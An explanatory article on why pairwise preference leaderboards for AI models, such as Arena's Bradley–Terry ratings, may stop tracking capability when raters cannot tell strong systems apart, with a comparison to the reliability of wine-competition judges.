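# When pairwise preference rankings stop tracking capability as systems surpass their raters

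## How pairwise votes become ratings

A pairwise preference ranking orders a set of items by repeatedly asking people which of two they prefer. Psychologists have used the method since the 1920s to measure qualities that can't be measured directly, such as the excellence of handwriting, and statisticians use closely related methods to rate sports teams and chess players. Since 2023, pairwise ranking has also been a prominent way to rank AI systems. Part of its appeal is that it needs no answer key. But votes reflect only what voters notice, and AI systems now do some tasks better than most of the people who compare them.

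The best-known platform for pairwise votes is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena; "arena" is now the common word for any such site. A visitor enters a request of their choice, and two unnamed language models answer side by side. The site reveals the models' names only after the visitor picks the answer they prefer. It then draws a new pair of models for the next request, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Arena's *FAQ* states that votes cast after the names are visible do not count towards the ranking.

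*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform where visitors could vote for one of two answers or, if undecided, choose "tie" or "both are bad". It asked for comparisons instead of marks because it is hard to hold a crowd of strangers to one grading rubric. The rater is whoever casts the vote, whether a member of the public, an expert or another AI model. A decisive vote is a vote for one of the two answers.

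On 22 November 2026, the text ranking of Arena (2026) was based on 9,241,799 votes about 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a rating of 1,527, seven points above the second-place model. The meaning of a seven-point lead depends on the formula that turns votes into ratings.

### The formula

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry set out in 1952. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the idea further back, to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Each system gets a single number, its rating. The chance that system A beats system B depends only on the gap d between their ratings:

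P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The 10 and the 400 are conventions from chess, and the ratings are measured in Elo points, named after the chess statistician Arpad Elo. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one in favor of the higher-rated system. With a gap of 100 points, the higher-rated system has about a 64% chance of winning, because 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56 and 1/1.56 is about 0.64.

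| Gap in Elo points | Chance that the higher-rated system wins |
| --- | --- |
| 400 | 91% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 20 | 53% |
| 7 | 51% |

The formula predicts that the leader in November 2026 would win about 51 of every 100 votes against the runner-up and only 55 against the fifteenth-place model, which was rated 34 points below the leader.

Rating gaps add up, unlike win percentages. If A is rated 100 points above B and B is rated 100 above C, then A is 200 above C and should win 76% of comparisons between them, even if no rater has ever compared A with C. A platform can therefore rank hundreds of models without comparing every pair equally often.

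### From votes to ratings

Ratings can't be observed directly, so they are usually estimated by maximum likelihood. For any proposed set of ratings, the formula gives the probability of the votes that raters cast, and a computer searches for the set that makes this probability highest. With two systems the search is trivial, because the best estimate of the gap is the one that predicts the observed win rate. If A wins 640 of 1,000 votes, the gap that predicts 64% is 100 points.

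With three or more systems, a single set of ratings rarely matches every result exactly. Suppose raters compare each pair of three systems, A, B and C, 100 times. A beats B 64 times, B beats C 64 times, and A beats C 70 times. The first two results suggest gaps of 100 points each, which would predict 76 wins for A over C, six more than A got. The best fit, called the maximum-likelihood solution, puts A about 83 points above B and B about 83 above C. It predicts about 62, 62 and 72 wins. Each prediction is slightly off, but every system's predicted total equals its actual total, which for A is 134 wins. This is always true of the maximum-likelihood solution. Ties need an extra rule, and Arena's early fits counted each one as half a win and half a loss.

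Chess federations reach their ratings by another route. Under the Elo system, every game moves both players' ratings at once:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the expected result comes from the formula above. With K at 32, a player facing an opponent rated 100 points lower gains about 12 points for a win and drops about 20 for a loss. Recent games count more than old ones, which suits human players because they improve and decline.

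Arena started with this method and dropped it within the year. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the research group that launched the platform, the ratings varied so much that the team began shuffling the same votes into 1,000 different orders and pooling the results. Most language models do not change between votes, and the platform holds the complete record, so the order of the votes should not matter. The team switched to fitting all votes in one batch, which gave steadier ratings and more accurate margins of error. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that a score updated after every game adapts to change but never converges, whereas a batch score converges on the true ratings, if true ratings exist.

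One weakness of the batch fit is that it treats each system as fixed. LMSYS at first pooled the votes for two versions of GPT-4, which were rated 1,201 and 1,152 once separated. One explanation LMSYS considered was that the voters had changed, not the model. Uneven data are another problem. In tests described in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent rankings when some models had far more comparisons than others. Arena reweights the votes so that uneven sampling does not bias the scores, as its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains. Reweighting does not make up for missing votes, so a model with few comparisons still has an uncertain rating.

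Only differences between ratings have meaning, whichever method produces them. Adding 500 points to every system changes no prediction. Arena multiplies its raw scores by 400 and adds 1,000 to bring them into the range of chess ratings, a step Angelopoulos and colleagues call "purely cosmetic". A rating of 1,527 therefore does not give a system's level of capability, if capability means how well the system does the task, as judged by an error-free check of the result. If every system improved and raters perceived the same improvement in each, the votes and ratings would not change. Readers also cannot compare the 1,527 of 2026 directly with the 1,217 that put GPT-4-Turbo on top in December 2023, unless enough systems appear in both sets of votes to link the two scales.

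### What a point measures

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist L. L. Thurstone explained why preference votes might follow a smooth curve. He considered a person comparing two specimens of handwriting. Each specimen produces a reaction in the observer, which Thurstone called the discriminal process. The reaction to any item varies around an average from one occasion to the next, and the item that makes the stronger impression at the moment of comparison wins.

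Thurstone's own model has noise in the shape of the normal bell curve. With a slightly skewed curve, the Gumbel distribution, the same story leads exactly to the Bradley–Terry formula, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, set out. The choice of curve matters less here than the size of the noise. Votes do not reveal it separately, so it ends up inside the ratings:

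rating gap = 174 × (difference in average impression ÷ size of the noise)

The 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. A rating gap is a difference in perceived quality, measured in units of the raters' noise. If the noise doubles, the gap halves, even though the systems haven't changed.

Thurstone worked through a case of this in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. Handwriting specimen B is better than A, and C is better than B. Each is also harder to judge than the one before, so the spread of observers' impressions grows by 50% at each step. B's average lies one of A's spreads above A's average, and C's lies one of B's spreads above B's, so the improvement from B to C is 50% larger than the improvement from A to B. Yet observers prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B equally often. Both steps would measure about 156 Elo points, so anyone who judged progress by the ratings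 would conclude that the two improvements were equal.

A 64% share for A can mean that every rater is unsure, or that 64% of raters firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Sun and colleagues derive the formula from raters with fixed but differing preferences, and note that it also follows if the randomness is in the performances. On an arena, the requests, raters and answers all vary, and the vote total combines all three sources of variation.

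### What the model takes for granted

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all systems lie on one scale, so it cannot represent a cycle in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Fang and colleagues point out that n systems form n(n−1)/2 pairs, each of which could have its own win probability, but the model describes them all with n−1 rating gaps. Arena's 427 models form 90,951 pairs, which Bradley–Terry describes with 426 gaps.

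Whether one scale is a fair summary depends partly on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with the weaker Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 requests from each of several topics. GPT-4's win rate was about 97% on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations, which correspond to Elo gaps of well over 500 points and about 23 points. These figures are rough because each topic had only 30 requests, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance. An overall rating averages over such topics, so it can change when the mix of requests changes.

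Another assumption is that every rater has the same discrimination on every pair, where discrimination is how strongly votes respond to a real difference in capability. A rater who clicks at random has a discrimination of zero and pulls all rating gaps towards zero. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users whose voting patterns look arbitrary, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This filter can catch careless raters, but it may not help with careful raters who cannot tell two answers apart, and the formula has no separate term for them.

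The model also assumes that votes are independent of one another once the ratings are given. Independent errors average out as votes accumulate, but when many raters have a shared bias unrelated to capability, more votes only measure that bias more precisely. In May 2026 Arena reported two such biases in votes collected by turning ordinary chats into comparisons. Raters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit to estimate it and remove it from the ratings. This works for biases that someone has thought of and can record.

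Chiang and colleagues note that the fit stays statistically well behaved even if the Bradley–Terry formula is not quite right, provided the margins of error are computed with a suitably robust method. A narrow margin of error means that another large batch of similar votes would give nearly the same rating, but the calculation does not test whether those votes reflect capability.

### When a system surpasses its raters

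A system has surpassed its raters on a task when they can no longer tell which of two outputs is better in substance. This depends on whether they can check the outputs, which is separate from whether they could have produced them. Someone who cannot solve an equation may still be able to test a proposed solution by putting the numbers in. A competent programmer may miss a subtle flaw in a long program that they could have written themselves, given a week.

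Under this definition, raters can still notice gross failures. Someone with no medical training will notice when an answer breaks off in the middle, contradicts itself or is in the wrong language, but may not know which of two fluent diagnoses is correct. The same group of raters can therefore reliably separate bad systems from good ones without being able to tell which of the good ones is better.

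How much a rater notices also depends on time and tools. Chiang and colleagues took 160 public votes between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13b and showed the same answers, without the models' names, to two graduate students, who checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each comparison. The students agreed with each other 90% of the time, and with the original voters 73% and 78% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the public votes, and 89% and 87% of the students' votes. Those win rates correspond to Elo leads of roughly 250 points among the public and 330 to 370 among the students. The sample is small, and the better model won either way, but the voters missed some of the difference between the models even though this pair was easy to judge.

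As systems get stronger, raters miss more of the differences between them, which could affect the ranking in three ways. First, raters could end up guessing, so that votes split evenly and the order among the strongest systems depends on chance. Second, votes could shift to style, meaning features such as length, formatting and tone that can change without affecting whether the content is correct. Raters would still choose firmly and the rating gaps could stay wide, but the system with the most pleasing writing would rank first. Third, the order could survive in weakened form, because raters who mostly guess are still right slightly more often than wrong, and a very large number of votes can reveal small differences.

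Vote totals alone are not enough to determine whether a rating gap reflects capability. A wide, stable gap is equally consistent with a difference in style or capability, and a narrow gap may be due to chance or reflect a real order that needs more votes to confirm. Distinguishing these cases requires comparing the votes with outcomes verified by rules, tests or facts, independent of anyone's preference.

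## What happens to ratings when raters can barely tell systems apart

The simplest way for a ranking to lose its link to capability is for raters to make more random mistakes. Suppose that each mistake is independent of the others, and leave aside for now any shared bias, such as a common taste for long answers. How closely the ratings follow capability then depends on the raters' discrimination, which statisticians often write as γ, the Greek letter gamma:

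log-odds that A beats B = γ × (capability of A − capability of B)

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are zero when both systems are equally likely to win, and one unit equals 174 Elo points. If two systems' capabilities differ by 0.5 on some scale and γ is 1, the better one wins 62% of votes and leads by 87 points. If γ falls to 0.25, it wins 53% and leads by 22 points.

### Two explanations for a narrow gap

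Votes depend only on the product of γ and the capability difference, so neither can be estimated from votes alone. A difference of 2 with γ at 0.25 produces the same 62% win rate as a difference of 0.5 with γ at 1. If the two leading systems are 60 points apart one year and their successors are 30 points apart the next, the successors may be closer in capability, or the raters may have become half as good at telling them apart.

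Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls a comparison "hard because close" when the two answers are about equally good, and "hard because hidden" when one is much better but the evidence takes a lot of work to find, as when the other is fluent but contains a subtle error. Raters split nearly evenly on both kinds. Xing also proves that a better estimation method would not help, because for any list of capabilities that agrees with the majority on every pair, some set of γ values, one per pair, reproduces the observed win rates exactly.

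Having several raters judge the same systems helps a little. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate a separate γ for each judge along with the ratings. In one panel of eight AI judges, the estimates ranged from 3.5 down to 0.05, and a judge at 0.05 is close to guessing. But these estimates only compare the judges with one another. Doubling every capability difference and halving every γ leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a panel that became uniformly less sharp would produce the same votes as an unchanged panel judging more similar systems. Xu and colleagues also warn against reading γ "as a measure of objective correctness", because it reflects how firmly a judge follows the ranking implied by the panel's own votes.

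More careful raters can serve as an outside standard. In the LMSYS check described above, students who had verified the facts gave GPT-4-Turbo a wider lead over Llama-2-13b than the public did. If both groups were judging the same quality, the public's γ was roughly 70% of the students'.

### When perceived quality levels off

Raters may notice less and less of each new improvement. For example, in a series of six systems, each better than the last by the same amount, raters might see the first improvement clearly but see each later one as half as large as the one before it.

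| Systems compared | Rating gap | Stronger system wins | Decisive votes needed to detect the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 29 |
| 2 and 3 | 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 3 and 4 | 50 | 57.1% | 384 |
| 4 and 5 | 25 | 53.6% | 1,520 |
| 5 and 6 | 12.5 | 51.8% | 6,060 |

The ratings still put the systems in the correct order. The votes also fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, because each system still has a single perceived quality and the gaps add up, so a test of the model's fit would not reveal a problem. But system 6 is already 387.5 points above system 1, and if the pattern continues, no later system can be more than 400 points above system 1, so all future progress would add at most 12.5 points.

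The vote counts assume a common standard for statistical tests: 95% confidence, meaning that the test declares two equal systems different only 5% of the time, and 80% power, meaning that it detects a real gap of the stated size 80% of the time. Let p be the stronger system's true win rate. In n decisive votes between two closely matched systems, the observed win rate typically misses p by about 0.5/√n, which is its standard error. For 95% confidence, the observed rate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. For this to happen 80% of the time, p itself has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out. So p − 0.5 has to equal 2.8 × 0.5/√n, which rearranges to

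n = 1.96 / (p − 0.5)²

(The 1.96 in this formula is 1.4 squared. It matches the number of standard errors only by coincidence.) Near an even split, each Elo point adds about 0.14 percentage points to the win rate, so for narrow gaps

n ≈ 950,000 / (gap in Elo points)²

Halving the rating gap between two systems quadruples the number of votes needed to confirm which is better. Confirming a seven-point lead, like the one at the top of Arena in November 2026, would take about 19,000 decisive votes between the two models. If the series in the table continued, systems 10 and 11 would be 0.4 points apart, and confirming their order would take about 6 million decisive votes, two-thirds as many votes as Arena had collected for all its models combined.

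The total number of votes needed is higher because many votes have no winner. In the arena votes that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examines, 17.0% were "both are bad" and 18.7% were ties, which leaves about 64% decisive. At that rate, getting 6,060 decisive votes takes about 9,400 votes in total.

A platform can also estimate the gap between systems 5 and 6 indirectly, by comparing their results against system 4. However, the errors of the two measurements add up, so when all three systems are of similar strength, the indirect route takes about four times as many votes in total to reach the same precision as a direct comparison. It also assumes that the gap between 5 and 6 equals the difference between their gaps to 4, which may not be true.

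Xing proves that no test can avoid this growth. Any method that picks the better of two systems and is wrong at most 5% of the time needs at least 3.24/(γ × capability difference)² votes, or about 630 for a gap of 12.5 points. This is well below 6,060, partly because it is only a lower limit and partly because picking a winner is easier than passing the test above. But the minimum also quadruples when γ halves, so on a close pair, raters with half the discrimination must cast four times as many votes. If the public's γ were 70% of the students' on close pairs too, it would take about two public votes to match one student vote.

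### When most votes are guesses

Ratings can also shrink because some votes do not respond to the difference at all. Suppose that a share of the votes is informed, that informed voters prefer the better system with probability p, and that everyone else flips a coin:

win rate = informed share × p + (1 − informed share) × 0.5

If a quarter of votes are informed and the rest are random, a 90% win rate among informed voters becomes 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 60%, overall. This shrinks a 382-point lead to 70 points. Even if every informed voter prefers the better system, it wins only 62.5% of the votes, so no head-to-head gap can exceed 89 points. The ceiling is 191 points if half the votes are informed and 35 points if a tenth are.

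Votes can be effectively random for several reasons. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes apathetic votes, from users with no incentive to take care, from arbitrary votes on answers that are hard to tell apart, and notes that the two often look the same in the data. The requests themselves can also make votes random. If three quarters of visitors ask for something that every strong system does equally well, such as a short birthday message, only the remaining quarter of votes can separate the systems. The rating gap between two systems then can't exceed 89 points, even if the raters are flawless, as long as they have to pick a winner each time.

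If only a quarter of votes are informed and the rest are guesses, every win rate is only a quarter as far from 50% as it would otherwise be, so telling two systems apart takes 16 times as many votes. A pair that needs 100 informed votes would need 1,600 mixed ones. About 400 of these would be informed, four times as many as before, because they have to outweigh the noise from the other 1,200.

The informed share must also be at least twice the observed win rate minus one. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of the public votes in the LMSYS check, so at least 62% of those votes must have depended on something in the answers, whether substance or style. This minimum applies only to that pair, and the informed share may be far lower for two strong models.

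### Ratings that depend on who meets whom

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit a mixture of informed votes and guesses. Suppose informed voters prefer A to B 90% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. If their votes follow the model, they prefer A to C 98.8% of the time. If three quarters of all votes are guesses, the three win rates become 60%, 60% and 62.2%. A then leads B by 70.4 points and B leads C by the same amount, so A should lead C by 141. But in direct comparisons A leads C by only 86. No set of three ratings fits all three results, so the fitted ratings depend on which pairs the platform matches.

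| Pairs that the platform matches | A's rating lead over C |
| --- | --- |
| A with B, and B with C | 141 |
| All three pairs equally often | 105 |
| Only A with C | 86 |

Uneven matching can reverse the order of two systems. If a new system D is better than A but is matched only with C, the votes can put D at most 89 points above C, however good it is. If A is matched only with B, and B is also matched with C, A ends up 141 points above C and so at least 52 points above D. More votes on the same pairs would make the wrong order look more certain.

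When a platform matches systems evenly, raters' guesses distort the gaps between ratings but leave the order intact. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) prove in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that if a platform draws opponents uniformly at random and has unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks systems by their average win rate. This order is correct whenever a better system does at least as well as a worse one against every opponent, a property called strong stochastic transitivity. A mixture of real judgements and random guesses has this property, because the guesses pull all win rates towards 50% without changing their order.

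Tang and colleagues also constructed a case with uneven matching where the fit fails. Among five players, player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but the two never meet. Player 3 meets only the weakest player and wins 99% of the time. Player 2 would beat the weakest player just as often, but they are linked only through player 4. Player 2 beats player 4 in 70% of games, and player 4 beats the weakest player in just 51%. With unlimited data, player 3's rating ends up about 640 points above player 2's. In a simulation with 10,000 games, the two players' confidence intervals were far apart, so the wrong order looked certain.

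In about 1.5 million Arena votes, Tang and colleagues found that strong models tended to be matched with other strong models, with a correlation of 0.37 between opponents' ratings. Their tests also rejected the Bradley–Terry model on these votes. But ordinary Elo ratings predicted the next vote slightly better than more flexible rating systems, which suggests that the misfit was small.

### When discrimination differs from pair to pair

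Comparing every pair of systems equally often does not prevent a wrong ranking if raters discriminate well on some pairs and poorly on others. In one version of Xing's three-system example, where A is the best and C the worst, raters prefer A to B and A to C about 60% of the time each, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better system in every pair, but B's average win rate is 64% and A's is 60%, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes the same failure in games, where a player who beats everyone narrowly can rank below one who beats weak opponents decisively.

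Discrimination varies between pairs on Arena, and it is higher rather than lower for closely related models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Votes alone cannot identify a separate γ for every pair, so before looking at any votes they sorted the pairs by how closely the models were related, then estimated one multiplier for each kind of relation. Votes between two versions of the same model were as one-sided as if the rating gap were 37% wider. The figure was 26% for different sizes of one model generation and 12% for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%. Those percentages correspond to leads of about 105 and 73 points.

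If limited attention were the main influence, comparisons between near-copies should look less decisive, because the differences are harder to spot. Bakshi and colleagues suggest instead that near-copies share most of their quirks, so the comparison depends on the few details in which they differ. In Thurstone's terms, a rater's impressions of the two answers rise and fall together, which leaves less noise in the difference between them. Near-copies also tie more often, with no winner in about 44% of votes between versions of one model, against 35% for unrelated models.

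Xing looked for another symptom in a smaller set of Arena votes: cycles that no single scale can represent. Dropping ties and rarely matched pairs left 15,001 votes between 32 models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% expected by chance. The excess was largest for coding requests, where checking an answer may take more attention. Xing cautions that pooling different requests and raters can also create cycles, so the result does not establish limited attention as the cause.

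The Bradley–Terry model's errors on Arena are statistically clear but fairly small. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for relatedness, the order of the leaderboard barely changed. But an error of a few points matters more when systems are only a few points apart.

One remedy is to score systems without the formula. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) defines a system's score directly from its chances of winning against each opponent, for example as the average of those chances. This average would preserve the correct order even with guesses mixed in and uneven matching, as long as every pair has some chance of meeting. It would not restore the lost precision, because the guesses still pull every average towards 50%.

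### When raters cannot tell at all

When γ is zero, every vote is a coin flip. Six systems have 720 possible orders, and if the systems are matched evenly, the correct order is no more likely than any other. Extra votes bring the ratings closer together without making the order more accurate. After 100 votes between two systems, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 35 points. After 10,000 votes the gap is about 3.5 points, but one system still comes first. Xing proves that when γ is zero, no test can do better than guess which of the two systems is more capable, however many votes it uses.

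Even a slight ability to tell systems apart can make the majority verdict of many raters reliable. In 1785, the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. If voters choose independently between a right and a wrong answer, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. Extra voters make no difference if that probability is exactly one half, and they make the majority increasingly likely to be wrong if it is lower.

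| Chance that each vote is right | Majority right with 101 votes | With 1,001 votes | With 10,001 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51.8% | 64% | 87% | 99.98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 48.2% | 36% | 13% | 0.02% |

The top row corresponds to the 12.5-point gap between systems 5 and 6. In a large crowd of independent voters, not everyone has to beat chance, as long as the average probability of choosing the better system stays clearly above one half, so a mixture of informed votes and guesses still favors that system. Guessing alone cannot push the average below one half. That happens only if something, such as a more confident tone, draws raters towards the worse answer.

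Public voters clearly beat chance when one model is much stronger than the other. In the LMSYS check, they mostly agreed with the students, and did so again on a second pair, GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5-Turbo. But the jury theorem requires voters to beat chance on the specific pair being compared, and agreement on these lopsided pairs is weak evidence that they can do so with two leading models that both give fluent, mostly correct answers.

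### What a confidence interval covers

The confidence intervals that leaderboards usually publish with ratings cover only sampling error, the chance variation in which votes came in. About 95% of 95% intervals contain the rating that unlimited similar votes would produce. After n decisive votes between two closely matched systems, the margin of error on their rating difference is about 680/√n points either way, or about 7 points after 10,000 votes.

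More votes reduce sampling error but not bias. Suppose two systems are equally capable, but raters' shared preference for one system's tone gives it a 10-point lead. After 100 votes, the margin of error is 68 points, and the confidence interval will usually include the true gap of zero. After a million votes, the margin is 0.7 points, and the interval will almost certainly exclude zero.

Using the wrong model can also make the intervals around ratings unreliable. Xu and colleagues simulated judges with different values of γ and fitted the votes with the standard Bradley–Terry model, which treats all judges alike. As the number of comparisons grew, the 95% intervals contained the true scores less often. Intervals from a model with a separate γ for each judge still contained them close to 95% of the time.

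Even the sampling error can be larger than a simple calculation suggests. Bakshi and colleagues found that the variance of votes in the 2024 data was 1.71 times what the Bradley–Terry model predicts for independent votes. If all the excess variance were noise, the model's margins of error would need to be about 30% wider. In the smaller 2025 data, the ratio was 1.13.

The interval also assumes a fixed mix of requests. Suppose system A wins 60% of votes on coding and 45% on everything else. If 30% of requests are about coding, A wins 49.5% overall and trails by 3 rating points. If half are about coding, A wins 52.5% and leads by 17. With enough votes, the interval around each result would be too narrow to include the other result.

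## Wine competitions: judges who agree on the bad and not on the best

Votes alone cannot show whether two items are close in quality or the raters are poor at telling them apart. Wine competition organizers can test their judges by pouring one wine into several glasses and hiding them among the others. These hidden replicates are identical, so any difference between a judge's scores for them is an error. No test settles which of two sound wines is better, so replicates can measure how consistent expert judges are, but not whether they are right.

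### From scores to pairwise orders

Wine judges rarely choose between two wines. They taste a flight, a series of similar wines served together, and give each wine a score or a medal. Pucilowski (2019), in *Observations on Wine Judging*, describes how this worked for 25 years at the California State Fair, where he was chief judge. Judges scored each flight in silence and could not confer while tasting.

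A judge's scores imply a pairwise order. If one wine gets 91 points and another 88, the judge prefers the first, and equal scores count as a tie. A flight of 30 wines gives 435 pairs per judge. Medals carry less information, because wines with the same medal count as tied.

Converting scores into a ranking discards the size of the differences between them, but that size may not mean much. The International Organisation of Vine and Wine, which writes rules for many competitions, sets the thresholds for Bronze, Silver and Gold at 80, 85 and 90 points. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) reports that an unusual number of some 8,400 scores under this system fell just below the thresholds. Some judges seem to choose a medal before they choose a score.

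Most competitions average the scores, and the average can contradict the majority. Suppose two judges put wine A one point above wine B, and a third puts B five points above A. B has the higher average, although A would win the pairwise vote by two to one.

Scores and medals from different competitions are also hard to compare. De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, list the rules of five large international competitions:

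| Competition | Entries that win a medal | Lowest score for Gold | Award for 90 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decanter World Wine Awards | 82% | 95 | Silver |
| International Wine Challenge | 71% | 95 | Silver |
| International Wine & Spirit Competition | 83% | 90 | Gold |
| Mundus Vini | 30% | 90 | Gold |
| Concours Mondial de Bruxelles | 30% | 88 | Gold |

### Three glasses from one bottle

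The best-known test of wine judges came from Robert Hodgson, a small-winery owner in northern California and retired professor who had taught statistics. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Findings of wine contest study hard for critics to swallow*, he became curious when his wines won at some competitions and got nothing at others.

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) covers the California State Fair from 2005 to 2008. Each year, between 65 and 70 judges took the test in panels of four. Each panel received a flight of 30 wines that included triplicates, or sets of three glasses poured from the same bottle, so differences between bottles could not explain differences in their scores.

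About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores that ranged from Bronze to Gold or wider. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, and when they gave all three glasses of a wine the same score, they had usually rejected it.

Among judges who took the test in both 2005 and 2006, consistency in the first year did not predict consistency in the second (the correlation was −0.01). This is only weak evidence that all judges are equally consistent, because a few repeated wines give a rough estimate of any one judge's error. But it means a competition could not have improved its panels much by inviting back the previous year's most consistent judges.

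Hodgson also used analysis of variance, which splits the variation in a panel's scores by cause. Wine quality alone explained the scores in only about half of the panels. The judges on the other panels did not necessarily disagree about which wines were better. One judge may have been stricter than the others, which changes the scores but not that judge's order of the wines.

The repeated tastings can be used to estimate how often a judge would put two different wines in the right order. Hodgson's pooled standard deviation, which measures how much a judge's scores for the same wine typically vary, was 3.6 points. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 3.6 × √2, or 5.1 points. When one wine is truly 2 points better, that gap is 0.39 standard deviations, and a judge would prefer the better wine about 65% of the time.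 Averaging four judges' scores would halve the standard deviation to 1.8 points and raise the figure to 78%.

| True difference | One judge prefers the better wine | The average of four judges favors it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 58% | 65% |
| 2 points | 65% | 78% |
| 5 points | 84% | 98% |
| 10 points | 98% | over 99.9% |

On the Elo scale, the two-point difference is a lead of about 110 points with single judges and 224 with panels of four.

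These figures may be too optimistic for a real panel. "Truly better" means only that a judge would score the wine higher on average over many tastings. Judges can also have lasting differences in taste that do not show up in replicates, and members of a panel can make the same errors. Bodington cites evidence that knowledgeable tasters are more likely than novices to favor wines at the beginning or end of a sequence. If all judges shared a quarter of the error variance, a panel of four would favor the better wine 72% of the time instead of 78%. With that shared error, even an unlimited number of judges would reach only 78%, the same as four judges with independent errors.

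Longer flights may have made Hodgson's test harder than normal judging by tiring the judges' palates. Pucilowski recalls that flights at the State Fair usually had no more than 15 wines, half as many as the test flights.

### Why bad wines get consistent scores

Judges can be more consistent about bad wines than good ones even if they score both with the same error. With Hodgson's 3.6 points of scatter and medal thresholds of 80, 85 and 90, each glass of a wine that truly deserves 75 has a 92% chance of scoring below 80, so a judge denies it a medal all three times in 77% of cases. A wine in the middle of the Silver range gets the same award for all three glasses only about 16% of the time, because its true score is closer to a threshold.

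By the same arithmetic, a wine that truly deserves 95 should win Gold all three times in 77% of cases. So if judges repeat their rejections but not their Golds, one likely reason is that competitions receive some wines far below the lowest threshold but few far above the highest.

Scores from a French competition, the 2022 Citadelles du Vin, fit this explanation. De Nicolò and Dubois analyzed 124 dry white wines and 340 dry reds, each scored by a jury of five. The whites averaged 87.3 points, with the worst 15 points below that and the best only 7 above. But this long lower tail disappeared when they adjusted for how each judge used the scale, so it may partly reflect a few severe juries.

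Judges agree less often when the remaining wines are closer in quality, even if they judge as carefully as before. Suppose the wines' true quality varies as much as one judge's random error. Two judges' scores then have a correlation of 0.5, and the judges rank a randomly chosen pair of wines in the same order 67% of the time. If removing the weaker wines halves the spread in quality, the correlation falls to 0.2 and the judges agree on only 56% of pairs, compared with 50% if they were guessing.

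This calculation cannot establish whether the best wines really are so similar. The points come from the judges, whose perception of quality may level off near the top, and if no judge perceives a difference between two wines, replicates cannot reveal it.

### Are Gold medals a matter of luck?

In a second study, *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions*, Hodgson (2009) compared the results of more than 4,000 wines across competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47% won at least one Gold, but 84% of those Gold winners also received no award in another competition. Hodgson found that winning a Gold in one competition did not make a wine more likely to win a Gold in another, and concluded that chance greatly influences which wines win Golds.

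The two percentages are less informative than they look, because a wine that enters many competitions has many chances both to win and to fail. According to Meyer's *Fun With Statistics*, each wine had about a 9% chance of Gold in any one competition. At that rate, 48% of wines entered in seven competitions would win at least one Gold. Hodgson told the Los Angeles Times that among wines with five entries and at least one Gold, about 75% got no award in at least one of the other competitions. A 29% chance of getting no award in each of the other four would produce that figure. Gold winners may therefore have earned some medal in about 70% of their other entries, which could be well above the average for all entries.

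The number of Golds per wine is stronger evidence. Meyer reports that Hodgson took wines with the same number of entries, say five, and counted how many won no Gold, one Gold, two Golds and so on. The counts almost matched what you would get by flipping a coin five times for each wine, with the coin weighted to give Gold 9% of the time.

The table shows how much the wines could really differ in quality and still produce such a match. It gives the expected results for 1,000 wines with five entries each. The average chance of Gold is 9% in every column.

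| Golds won | All wines have a 9% chance | Half have a 5% chance and half 13% | A tenth have a 50% chance and the rest 4.4% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 624 | 636 | 720 |
| One | 309 | 288 | 182 |
| Two | 61 | 66 | 47 |
| Three or more | 6 | 10 | 51 |

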